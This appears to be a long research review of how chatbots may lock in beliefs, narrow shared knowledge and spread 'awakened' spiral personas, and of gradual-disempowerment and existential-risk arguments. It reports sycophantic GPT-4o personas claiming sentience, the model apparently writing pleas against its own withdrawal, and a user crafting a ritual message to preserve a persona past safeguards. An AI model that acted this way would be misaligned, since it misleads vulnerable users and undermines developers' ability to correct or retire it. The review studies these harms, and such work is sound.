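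The researchers trained an image classifier on those answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time. New participants then did the same task, and saw the classifier's answer only after giving their own. They chose "sad" about half the time at the start and 61% of the time by the last block of trials. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's, the bias didn't grow.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If the faces didn't help predict people's answers, and 53% of answers were "sad", the classifier would be right most often by answering "sad" every time. It did this when the researchers trained it on random answers with a bias of three percentage points towards "sad". When they trained it on accurate answers with the same bias, its bias stayed at three points. A biased AI is therefore most likely to amplify errors on questions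 that people answer inconsistently. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgements.

Participants shifted less when researchers told them the AI's answers came from a person, so the AI's reputation explains part of the effect. Hiring decisions seem open to the same influence. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes experiments in which people adopted the racial preferences of a moderately biased AI almost exactly.

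The face experiment didn't complete a second loop, because the researchers didn't train a new classifier on the answers of people the first one had influenced. With more loops, the bias might have kept growing or levelled off. Judging blurred emotions in half a second is also very different from discussing politics with a chatbot, because participants had little reason to hold any view firmly.

Something closer to a full loop can form within a single conversation, without retraining, as in the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed chat logs from people who showed delusional thinking. A statistical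 model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the person was the main driver. People had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while its influence on them lasted longer. But these people were unusual, and a loop in a private chat can't spread a belief to others unless the user repeats it or it enters training data.

### Losing ideas from the common stock

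Discussions of lock-in often mention two other kinds of collapse. In model collapse, developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote, and rare ideas disappear from the data. Suppose one text in a hundred mentions an unusual treatment, and the next model learns from 100 randomly chosen texts. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, and later models learn only from that model's output, the treatment is unlikely to come back.

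Developers can slow model collapse by keeping older human text and filtering out machine-written text. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that this wouldn't stop a loop that runs through people. If a chatbot has changed how someone thinks, their writing carries its influence even if they type every word themselves, and a program that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag it. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes an article about them.

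This narrowing of what people know is called knowledge collapse. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) credits the term to Peterson and links the problem to convenience, because asking a chatbot is becoming easier than using alternatives such as libraries. Since chatbots' answers are similar, relying on them can limit what people come across.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses the same term for a process that begins with good advice. In its model, someone who studies investing learns what suits her own circumstances and also adds a little to what everyone knows about investing. If an AI tells her what to buy, she has less reason to study. Her decision improves, but she adds nothing to common knowledge. If enough people do the same, general knowledge can eventually disappear, even though the personal advice is still accurate. The paper cites falling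 activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as a sign that this has begun.

The result depends on how readily people stop making an effort to learn. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that summaries of the model often omit this condition, and that curiosity, professional standards and institutional duties could keep people learning. In an extension of the model, AI systems also generate new knowledge, and general knowledge then falls to a low level instead of zero. AI has since proved major mathematical conjectures, so it clearly adds to general knowledge in some fields. It has less opportunity to do so where knowledge comes from direct contact with patients, customers or a neighbourhood.

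In knowledge collapse, unlike lock-in, people may end up knowing too little without being certain of anything false. But knowledge collapse could make lock-in more likely. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people resist the echoes only because they keep making their own measurements, and people who stop investigating for themselves no longer make them.

### Groups that mix people and AI

A population rarely consists entirely of people who rely on AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for what happens in between. If a share x of people use the same AI, the diversity of everyone's work is

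(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B,

where H is the average difference between two people who work alone, A is the difference between two people who use the AI, and B is the difference between one of each. Suppose H is 1, A is 0.6 and B is 1.1, because AI users write unlike everyone else. Diversity is then 1.02 when a fifth of people use the AI, 0.95 when half do and 0.6 when everyone does. A little AI can therefore add variety, even if universal use would remove a great deal.

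In their own experiment, people wrote short stories and scientific hypotheses with different amounts of help from AI. The writing generally became less diverse as more people used AI, and diversity fell most steeply when they copied its answers. It fell less when people worked with the AI in more detailed steps or when the AI drew on a mixture of models.

Several experiments put people and AI in the same network and let them build on one another's work. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 879 people and GPT-4o rewrote stories from their neighbours in a grid. The AI-only network began with the most varied stories but lost some of that variety over 25 rounds. The mixed network gained variety and ended with the most. People tended to keep the original characters and objects, while the AI introduced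 new themes but repeatedly wrote about outer space. Judging by the numbers of participants and AI calls, there was probably only one network of each kind, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), by contrast, human stories became less varied over repeated revisions and AI stories became slightly more varied, though the human stories remained much more diverse. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players guessed a hidden word after seeing the best earlier guess. Mixed groups scored highest. About 58% of their guesses were unique, compared with 37% in AI-only groups, but human-only groups tried a wider range. Some loss of variety was useful in this game because the group was getting closer to the answer.

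*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which networks of 25 members passed around statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. After eight rounds, polarisation, where 0 means that everyone takes the same position, was 0.20 in the mixed human-AI network, 0.45 in the human-only one and 0.36 on average in the AI-only ones. The mixed network's score was low partly because the view that red meat is not to blame disappeared. Lower polarisation may therefore mean that people have found common ground or, as the lock-in hypothesis predicts, that one side has vanished.

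The difference could also be chance. Gaubert and colleagues ran the mixed and human-only networks only once each. They ran the AI-only network 21 times, and the reported margin of error implies that results typically varied by about 0.3 between runs, which is more than the gap between the mixed and human-only networks. They also instructed participants to write what the group would agree with, which encouraged them to converge.

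Groups of only AI agents seem especially prone to following one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online "worlds". When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, different songs became hits in different worlds, though good songs tended to recover over time. The new study gave song titles and lyrics to AI agents, testing 13 language models. When the agents could see how many recommendations each song had, their choices moved about nine times as far from independent judgement as people's had, and they were less able to correct an early mistake.

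The comparison with people is rough because the songs and tasks differed. The more capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level in the version that ranked songs by popularity. But if AI agents increasingly choose what other agents and people read, a loop could form with very little human opinion in it.

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes from such work that the outcome depends on which people and machines are in a group, in what proportions and how they are connected. None of these network experiments tested the whole lock-in hypothesis, because the language models responded to new messages but weren't retrained between rounds.

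### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would have to control both directions of influence. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised trials, run either by AI companies or with a browser extension that changes what a chatbot tells its users. Randomising individuals would not be enough if they all use the same chatbot, because people in the comparison group would also receive beliefs that it learned from everyone else. Researchers would need to randomise whole populations, as the Music Lab experiment did with its separate worlds.

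For example, researchers could recruit 60 groups of 50 people and ask them questions whose answers will become known within a few months. Each group in the first third would use a chatbot retrained every week on that group's conversations. The second third would use a chatbot retrained equally often on conversations from people who have never used it, and the rest would have no chatbot. Comparing the first two conditions would separate the effect of the loop from the effects of retraining and of using a chatbot at all.

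Halfway through, every group would receive strong new evidence, some of it contradicting what most members believed. If the lock-in hypothesis is right, groups in the first condition should become more confident without becoming more accurate, settle on different answers from one another, and respond least to the new evidence. A fall in diversity alone wouldn't count, since people who learn the truth also become more alike. The researchers could also estimate the two trust values by measuring how far people move towards the chatbot's answers and how far retraining moves the chatbot towards theirs. If the product of these values were well below 1 and groups in the first condition changed their minds as readily as the others, the case for lock-in would be much weaker.

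## Do chatbot personas spread from person to person?

People share texts that lead other people's chatbots to take on the same kind of persona, but most known cases probably began separately among users of one model, GPT-4o. A persona is a character, with its own manner and claims, that a model takes on in conversation. In the spring of 2025, many people reported that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a conscious being, and the personas they described were strangely alike. If these personas spread because their messages led people to copy them, whether or not this benefited those people, they would be a clear case of memetic harm.

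### The spiral personas

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, calls these characters "spiral personas" after a symbol they often use. Lopez found almost none before January 2025, a few over the next few months and a sudden rise at the start of April. The rise began about three weeks before the notoriously sycophantic GPT-4o update, so she suspects an earlier update, released on 27 March. Users also attributed the rise to ChatGPT's new ability to remember past chats, but OpenAI launched that feature on 10 April, after the rise had started.

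Typically, a user with an ordinary Reddit account announced that their chatbot had awakened, then posted a long statement in its name. Posts about AI, mostly written by the chatbot, soon replaced the user's earlier topics. Users called a person and their chatbot a "dyad". CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, an update Lopez wrote in March 2026, reports that in about 30% of cases the pair went on to a project such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. By July 2025 some users were just pasting chatbot messages into threads, where other users' chatbots answered them. One exchange continued in base64, a standard encoding that people can't read at sight. Lopez says the timing varied a good deal, and that she put the stages in this order partly to tell the story.

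Two kinds of text helped the personas recur. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to evoke a spiral persona in anyone's chat. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. "Spores" record the details of one particular persona so that its user can restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. People shared both on Reddit, Discord and their own websites, along with manifestos often written with the stated aim of getting into the training data of future models. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* describes communities that make heavy use of words such as "recursion", "resonance" and "lattice". It also reports that Lopez rejects the word "cult", because the people organise themselves and the AI systems don't act together.

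Lopez searched by hand through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands. She had no count of people who used GPT-4o in the same way and were unaffected, so she can't tell from her search how common the personas were or confirm the risk factors she suggests, which include psychedelics, heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. Forums about awakened AI would attract many mystics even if mysticism didn't affect the risk. The search also favoured people who posted a lot, and would have missed anyone who didn't post about their persona.

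Lopez says that psychosis is the exception. Many cases struck her as benign, and she mentions one in which a persona seems to have prevented a suicide. She still considers most of the personas harmful, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs.

### How a kindly persona can serve a harmful pattern

Lopez compares the harmful personas to parasites, which live at the expense of a host without necessarily intending anything. Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, asks what this comparison predicts. He first argues that the thing that reproduces is a pattern of text, not the persona. People copy the pattern, which can sit in a prompt, a forum post or someone's memory. A model produces the persona when it receives the pattern, much as a body produces a cough when it has a cold.

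A pattern can therefore do harm even if the persona is kind in every message. Suppose two seeds circulate in equal numbers. One produces a persona that ends each chat calmly, and the other produces one that talks about its dread of being forgotten. People feel sorry for the fearful persona and share its seed, so the number of fearful seeds doubles every month while the number of calm seeds stays the same. After five months, the fearful seeds outnumber the calm ones 32 to 1. Nobody planned this, and the fearful persona may be nothing but affectionate while its users lose sleep and friends. Douglas concludes that a persona's good intentions, even sincere ones, are no reason to be less cautious. The same applies to expressions of suffering, which could become common through copying whether or not anything is suffering.

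Biologists expect a parasite's harmfulness to depend on how it travels. Taking more from the host can help a parasite to multiply, but a host that dies too early passes nothing on. Douglas applies this trade-off to four routes:

| Route | What the user must do | Harm the route can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Keep coming back for weeks or months | Low |
| Posts on Reddit or Discord | Stay well enough to post | Higher |
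| Writings for future training data | Upload the text once | Highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No limit, but no clear push towards harm |

Long relationships should favour personas that leave users able to function, because a user in hospital can't keep up a daily chat. Spread through manifestos depends less on the user's health, since a manifesto stays online whatever happens to the person who posted it. Public posts fall in between, because a visibly unwell person makes a poor advocate, but a dramatic breakdown can attract attention.

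The argument has a gap, because a route that tolerates harm won't produce it unless the harm also helps the text spread. Selection would also be slow on the training-data route, because a manifesto can't take effect until a new model is trained, whereas a Reddit post may get a response within hours. Douglas acknowledges other differences from biology: people can mix texts freely, companies replace models every few months, and both users and models can redesign a seed deliberately instead of relying on chance variation. One reader objected that training, not natural selection, produces a model's behaviour. That is true of the model, but users do copy, alter and discard seeds, and selection requires little more than that.

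### The predictions for late 2026

Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to a particular route or audience. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, he wrote, that would be evidence against strong selection. He also expected useful behaviours, such as seeking continuity and spreading seeds, to persist while spirals and alchemical symbols were replaced by other imagery. If companies suppressed the personas, he expected subtler versions to appear within months.

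No systematic survey seems to have tested these predictions, and the scattered evidence gives them little support. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, August 2026) still described a single family of themes centred on the spiral. This is only weak evidence against separate strains and changing symbols, because the paper draws largely on reports from 2025.

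The evidence of evasion is also hard to interpret. Users were already exchanging coded messages in 2025, before Douglas made his prediction. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite safeguards, then pasted the message into one conversation after another and kept revising it. The user was trying to get round a countermeasure, but because a person was deliberately designing the message, this isn't evidence of blind selection.

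An experiment in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the idea that behaviour outlasts content. The researchers passed ideas along chains of AI agents (models that act with some independence) that met briefly and kept only their files between meetings. Some ideologies faded or changed over ten handovers but kept spreading just as well. However, the researchers had developed these ideas to spread. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they found several attempts to start something similar but no sign that any had been very successful.

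Douglas acknowledged that a small affected population might produce too few generations of copying for strains to emerge. The population seems to have shrunk, so the predictions may never get a fair test.

### Contagion or a common cause?

A thousand similar personas could come from seeds that people passed on, or from one model that responded in the same way to a thousand people who had never been in contact. Counting the personas can't distinguish between these explanations, just as counting sick wedding guests can't show whether they infected one another or ate the same fish.

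Most of the evidence about how cases began points to a common cause. The cases appeared suddenly among users of one model, and Lopez found hardly any that didn't involve ChatGPT. In the few full transcripts she obtained, the user had often started with a seed, but she wrote in a later article that the behaviour usually arose spontaneously. Some users were upset to find "their" discoveries in other people's posts and thought someone had stolen them. They are unlikely to have reacted this way if they had knowingly picked up the ideas from a forum.

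The withdrawal of GPT-4o was a rough test. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and restored it a few days later, after paying users protested. An OpenAI employee said that the model had clearly written many of the pleas to restore it. OpenAI (2026) then announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026. Lopez noticed the phenomenon subsiding from August 2025, and by March 2026 about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about spirals. A reader of Douglas's essay wrote that the loss of GPT-4o seemed to have stopped new cases from appearing at scale.

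Existing personas could outlast the model. Some users had copied theirs to other companies' chatbots, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that others were making their own replacements. Lopez also found a few cases that began after 7 August. But newer models sometimes ended a persona. One user who had believed for six months that ChatGPT was conscious gave up the belief after Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged ChatGPT's claims.

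Contagion and a common cause can operate together. Suppose GPT-4o produces 1,000 cases by itself, and every two affected people draw in one more on average. The first 1,000 cases lead to 500 more, those lead to 250, and the total approaches 2,000. Sharing doubles the number of cases, but the spread eventually stops if GPT-4o stops producing new ones. If each person drew in more than one other on average, the number would keep growing even without GPT-4o.

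The decline after August 2025 fits a figure below one, though nobody has estimated it. The decline could also have happened because the fashion faded, moderators removed posts or people got tired of ridicule. OpenAI could learn much more by checking its own records for how often users pasted in a seed before a persona appeared. If they rarely did, contagion through seeds could explain only a small share of cases.

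### Why did the personas resemble one another?

If the personas have a common cause, it must explain why the model produced the same character again and again. Sycophancy explains only part of this. A chatbot that agrees with everyone will encourage a user who wonders whether it is conscious, but it would encourage a user's theory about tax reform just as readily, so the spirals and talk of resonance must have another source.

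The psychiatrist Tom Pollak (2026) suggests three sources that work together. Training data contain a lot of myths, science fiction and spiritual writing. Users bring their own hopes, such as a wish for company or for a special mission. The conversation then combines the two, as the chatbot returns the user's fragmentary ideas in a more coherent form with added praise.

Models produce similar themes without a mystically inclined user. Lopez notes that when Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, their conversations tended to drift towards spiritual language, and one message was full of spiral emojis. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that the most common theme on Moltbook was the agents' own sentience and autonomy, accounting for 31% of posts. This is weaker evidence, because people set up the agents and the agents could read one another's posts.

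The agent experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues separate the effects of the model and of selection. The researchers asked a model to write ideas that would spread. Over several rounds, they kept the ideas that spread best and had the model vary them. Themes such as resonance and consciousness were about as common in the model's untested first drafts as in the winners, and most other models tested had the same tendency. The themes therefore came mainly from the models' existing association between mystical language and spreading ideas. Selection may still have played a part, since ideas spread somewhat less well on average after the researchers removed the themes.

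Role play is another plausible explanation. Models are trained to continue a text in a fitting way, and a user who asks a machine whether it is secretly awake has set up a familiar scene from science fiction. This would explain why seeds also work on other models. It explains less well why GPT-4o took on the role with so little prompting, which Lopez thinks almost no other model did. Some users may also be role-playing, and it is hard to tell from a post whether its author is sincere.

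Vulnerability and subculture help to explain who was affected, but not when, since there were plenty of mystics and people with a history of mental illness before April 2025. Online communities can explain how users came to share terms, such as "Flamebearer" for the human half of a dyad, after they met. Lopez doesn't know whether another common term, "the ache" of having no memory between chats, arose separately in many conversations or spread from a few.

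The manifestos meant for training data can't have caused the first wave, since Lopez found almost none from before 2025. They could still influence later models. Pollak and colleagues mention academics who invented an eye disease in 2024 and described it in two obviously bogus papers, after which chatbots told users it was real. But a chatbot that searches the web could have found the papers without being trained on them, and nobody has shown that writings about spirals changed a later model.

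### Which false beliefs?

Chatbot personas are parasitic only if they cause harm, and Lopez says most of the harm lies in false beliefs that her article hardly describes. One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that if users think they are helping new minds in distress, then posting the minds' messages is misguided altruism. Describing Christianity as a peculiar text that infects its hosts would likewise leave out the main reason Christians share the Bible, which is that they believe it.

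Another reader defended the parasite view by pointing out that a claim can spread whether or not it is true. This doesn't answer the objection, because predicting which text will spread requires knowing why people pass it on, and their beliefs are probably a large part of the reason. Lopez replied that she hadn't wanted to psychoanalyse strangers or expose them to hostility. She added that altruism and curiosity don't rule out parasitism, and that many users also seemed motivated by an inflated sense of their own importance.

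Believing that a chatbot is conscious does not by itself make someone deluded. Pollak and colleagues cite polling in which around 10% of adults said that AI is already conscious, and standard definitions of delusion make allowance for beliefs that are common in a person's culture. The chat logs studied by Moore and colleagues contain clearer examples of delusion. About half of their 19 participants developed pseudoscientific theories about subjects such as faster-than-light travel. Four thought they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them. One participant moved from the belief that AI is sentient, which philosophers still debate, to the belief that OpenAI was committing genocide, and concluded that its employees had to die.

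### How common are delusion-like conversations?

The most widely cited figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, the company estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) calculates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time is about 560,000 people, but warns that the figure doesn't separate delusions associated with AI from psychosis in general.

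These people may well have been ill anyway. Roughly 1 person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, and at that rate about 2.7 million ChatGPT users would have it. OpenAI's estimate is therefore a count of users in apparent crisis, whether or not ChatGPT caused the crisis. Its figure of 0.07% is close to the 0.076% of Claude conversations in which Sharma and colleagues saw severe potential to distort reality, but this is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms and Sharma and colleagues counted conversations that might mislead. Neither figure measures spiral personas, since most of the people Lopez describes were not psychotic.

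Moore and colleagues studied a far smaller group in much more detail. Their 19 participants exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o where the model was known. A language model labelled the messages and agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The researchers recruited people who reported harm and left out logs with no sign of delusion, so these rates don't represent ordinary users.

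The logs also show how a user and a chatbot can build up a persona together. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Many of them came from the same support group, so they may have had more in common than affected users in general. But the group formed in response to the harm, so the group is unlikely to have caused it.

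Some psychiatrists describe these cases as a technological *folie à deux*, the old name for a delusion that a psychotic person passes to someone close to them. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, so the term is at best a figure of speech. It also finds that the published cases are a mix of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and brief psychotic episodes. A single illness spreading from person to person would probably look more uniform, whereas a shared trigger could easily set off different illnesses in different people.

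Clinical records have produced few cases so far. Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large sample of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports that an unusually high share of the known cases are first episodes of psychosis. Pollak and colleagues add that many of the patients are older than people usually are when a psychotic illness begins. Chatbots may be triggering illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well, but journalists and doctors are also more likely to notice a middle-aged professional who suddenly becomes psychotic than a long-term patient whose delusions now feature ChatGPT. Comparing how often heavy users had first episodes before and after the spring of 2025 would help distinguish these explanations.

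## Could cultural change through AI cost people control of their future?

Today's chatbots can weaken people's control over their culture, but a permanent loss would probably require AI systems that make, spread and act on ideas with little human involvement. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues make the best-known argument that this could happen. They describe people slowly losing influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over their roles. They argue that people could lose control without any AI seizing power, even if every system did what its designers intended.

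*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must have no realistic means of getting it back. A dictatorship that its citizens could still overthrow doesn't meet the second condition. Both conditions could be met while people were still numerous and prosperous. Elections might continue, for example, but no longer affect any important decision.

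### Why it matters that people carry culture

The cultural part of the argument has four premises:

1. Culture has stayed roughly good for people because it needed people to carry it.
2. AI can make, select and receive culture without people.
3. Ideas and practices that harm people could therefore persist.
4. Culture shapes the economy and the state, and they shape it in turn.

An idea that ruins its followers tends to die out, because it depends on people to spread it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, dwindled to almost nothing once converts stopped arriving. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) calls this dependence on people a weak but real guardrail. It is weak because a practice can injure many people without destroying the community that keeps it up, as foot-binding did for centuries in China. But people also protect themselves by arguing against a custom, ignoring it or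 teaching their children something else. Sahoo's premise is more convincing if it includes this protection, which also disappears if people are no longer the ones spreading ideas.

AI already helps produce, pass on and select culture. People can also talk through their values with it, which Sahoo considers the most profound change. AI systems can be the audience too, as on Moltbook, where agents read and answer one another's posts. Nobody has yet shown AI systems sustaining a culture that people neither follow nor pay for.

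Harmful practices could persist even if AI only partly replaced people. Suppose an unhealthy diet starts with 1,000 followers. Each month, new recruits add 10% to its following, and 15% of followers give up because they feel ill. After five years, fewer than 50 are left. If chatbots bring in another 8% each month, the diet instead grows by 3% a month and has almost 6,000 followers after five years, even though it makes people just as ill. A developer who noticed this could stop the chatbots from recommending the diet. The diet would persist only if nobody noticed or if someone had a reason to let it continue, such as a company that earns money from the recommendations.

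A cultural problem could become a loss of control through its links to the economy and the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to represent them. AI could also give that state more influence over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Sahoo goes further and argues that the process starts with culture, with distorted values producing bad politics, bad politics producing bad economic rules, and those rules speeding up AI adoption. As evidence, Sahoo says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted election results. But the main work cited for this is a 2014 essay, which is too early to have measured most of these effects. The causes could just as well run the other way, with companies adopting AI to save money and people's values adjusting afterwards.

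### Can a loss of values hide itself?

Sahoo uses the term "memetic capture" for a process in which AI agents gradually displace people in producing, choosing, passing on and arguing about culture. Culture then no longer mainly serves people or responds to what they want, and people can no longer recognise what has happened.

One of Sahoo's examples is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that professed love for users and threatened some of them in February 2023. Accounts of Sydney quickly appeared in the press and on social media, where they could enter training data. According to Sahoo, users could then easily prompt other companies' models to behave like Sydney, which suggests that the training loop, rather than people, spread the persona. But people did much of the spreading, since they wrote many of the accounts and deliberately prompted models to produce the persona. Newspapers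 also reported on Sydney within days, which makes it an odd example of a process that nobody can recognise.

Sahoo's strongest claim is that cultural loss keeps people from noticing it. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting. But culture shapes what people want, so if AI changes their values, they may feel they have changed their minds rather than lost something. Where Sahoo first makes this claim, the only support is a citation to Sahoo's earlier paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026). That paper mainly argues that institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay, hand more decisions to AI and lose the ability to take them back. This could happen even if everyone's values stayed the same.

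The definition of memetic capture includes people's failure to recognise the process, so it can't supply the missing evidence. If nobody could ever detect the loss, we would expect people in a captured culture to be content, just as we would in a healthy one. A survey in which 90% of people were happy with their culture therefore couldn't show which kind they lived in. Complaints about AI's effect on culture, such as Sahoo's paper, would show that capture was at least incomplete.

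Researchers could test a weaker claim, that AI makes people less likely to notice changes in their own values. They could ask people to describe their values, then randomly assign them to use chatbots with different slants, or no chatbot, for a year. Afterwards they would measure whether people's values had moved towards the chatbot's slant and ask them whether they thought they had changed. After several months without the chatbot, participants would read their original answers and say whether they endorsed their original values or the new ones. If they had changed without noticing and then rejected the new values, that would be good evidence of a hidden loss. If they had noticed the change and still endorsed it, it would look more like an ordinary change of mind.

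For a whole society, old surveys, letters and laws can provide a similar comparison. Sahoo also assumes that outsiders can detect the drift, and proposes a cultural influence index to detect it. But the index's diversity measure would miss a decline that affected AI output and human culture equally.

The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues shows how hard a hidden loss is to find. Users often asked the chatbot for moral verdicts on people in their lives and rarely disagreed with the answers. Yet the researchers detected no case in which a user had adopted a judgement that went against their own values. They could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation, so they could not have told a hidden loss from no loss at all. In the separate set of rated conversations, some users did regret a value judgement, so people can sometimes notice such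 a loss.

Most users who adopted a false belief kept believing it, whereas people who sent messages that Claude had written often felt immediately that the words weren't their own. This might suggest that people notice more easily when a chatbot acts for them than when it changes what they believe. But the researchers identified the harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret, so they were bound to find regret in those cases.

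Some beliefs could lead people to welcome losing control of their future, which is the kind of change in values that Sahoo fears. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes ideologies that present AI's replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable, and predicts that they will spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about AI's risks. But people who hold these ideologies tend to argue for them openly, so others can see them spreading and argue back.

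### Many small harms and one large shock

Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's prospects. People have usually imagined it as a single event, and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk decisive. The standard example is a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips that takes over the world's resources to do so. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which gradually weaken society until some further event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the distinction to argue that debates about AI safety should consider a wider range of causes.

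Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and each successful manipulation leaves people more open to the next. AI has also eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is widespread, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust the news or one another can't agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

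In this scenario, manipulation makes it harder to recover from the blackout but doesn't cause it. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a severe shock each year, and society fails to recover from 1% of such shocks. The chance of a permanent collapse within 50 years is then about 2.5%. If distrust raises the failure rate to 10%, the chance of collapse rises to about 22%, even though shocks are no more frequent.

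These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how much chatbots affect a society's ability to recover. Most of the manipulation Kasirzadeh describes is also deliberate. But sycophantic chatbots could damage trust in a similar way without anyone intending it, by telling both sides of every dispute that they were right. Their effect would be hard to separate from the effects of unemployment, surveillance and war.

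Past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more closely connected, and points out how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But connections can also speed up recovery. Scientists shared the COVID-19 virus's genome within weeks and had vaccines within a year.

People could lose control of their future through gradual disempowerment even if society stays rich and orderly. Without a collapse, they might find it harder to see when to object.

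### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both scenarios leave out much of what people do when a technology threatens them. In his view, the scenarios include only reinforcing feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same, and omit balancing feedback, which works against a change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. If more AI in daily life makes more people oppose it, their opposition could slow or reverse its spread.

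People's reactions also depend on how they interpret events. Jedlička gives the classic example of customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing and cause it to fail by all withdrawing their money. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames it. People can even react to an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the development or use of AI. If a forecast of disempowerment is widely believed, people's reactions to it could therefore help prevent that outcome.

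Conflict is common when technology disrupts people's lives. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths because their institutions differ. The European Union, for example, has stricter AI laws than the United States and a stronger tradition of protecting workers. A global loss of control is less likely if some countries resist it, although competition from the others might pressure them to give way.

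Jedlička overstates his case when he says the scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions a threshold beyond which balancing feedback can no longer contain the damage. By Jedlička's own account, Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI-equipped security forces to keep it in check. His objection is stronger as a complaint about missing detail, since neither scenario examines closely who would resist, how, or at what stage.

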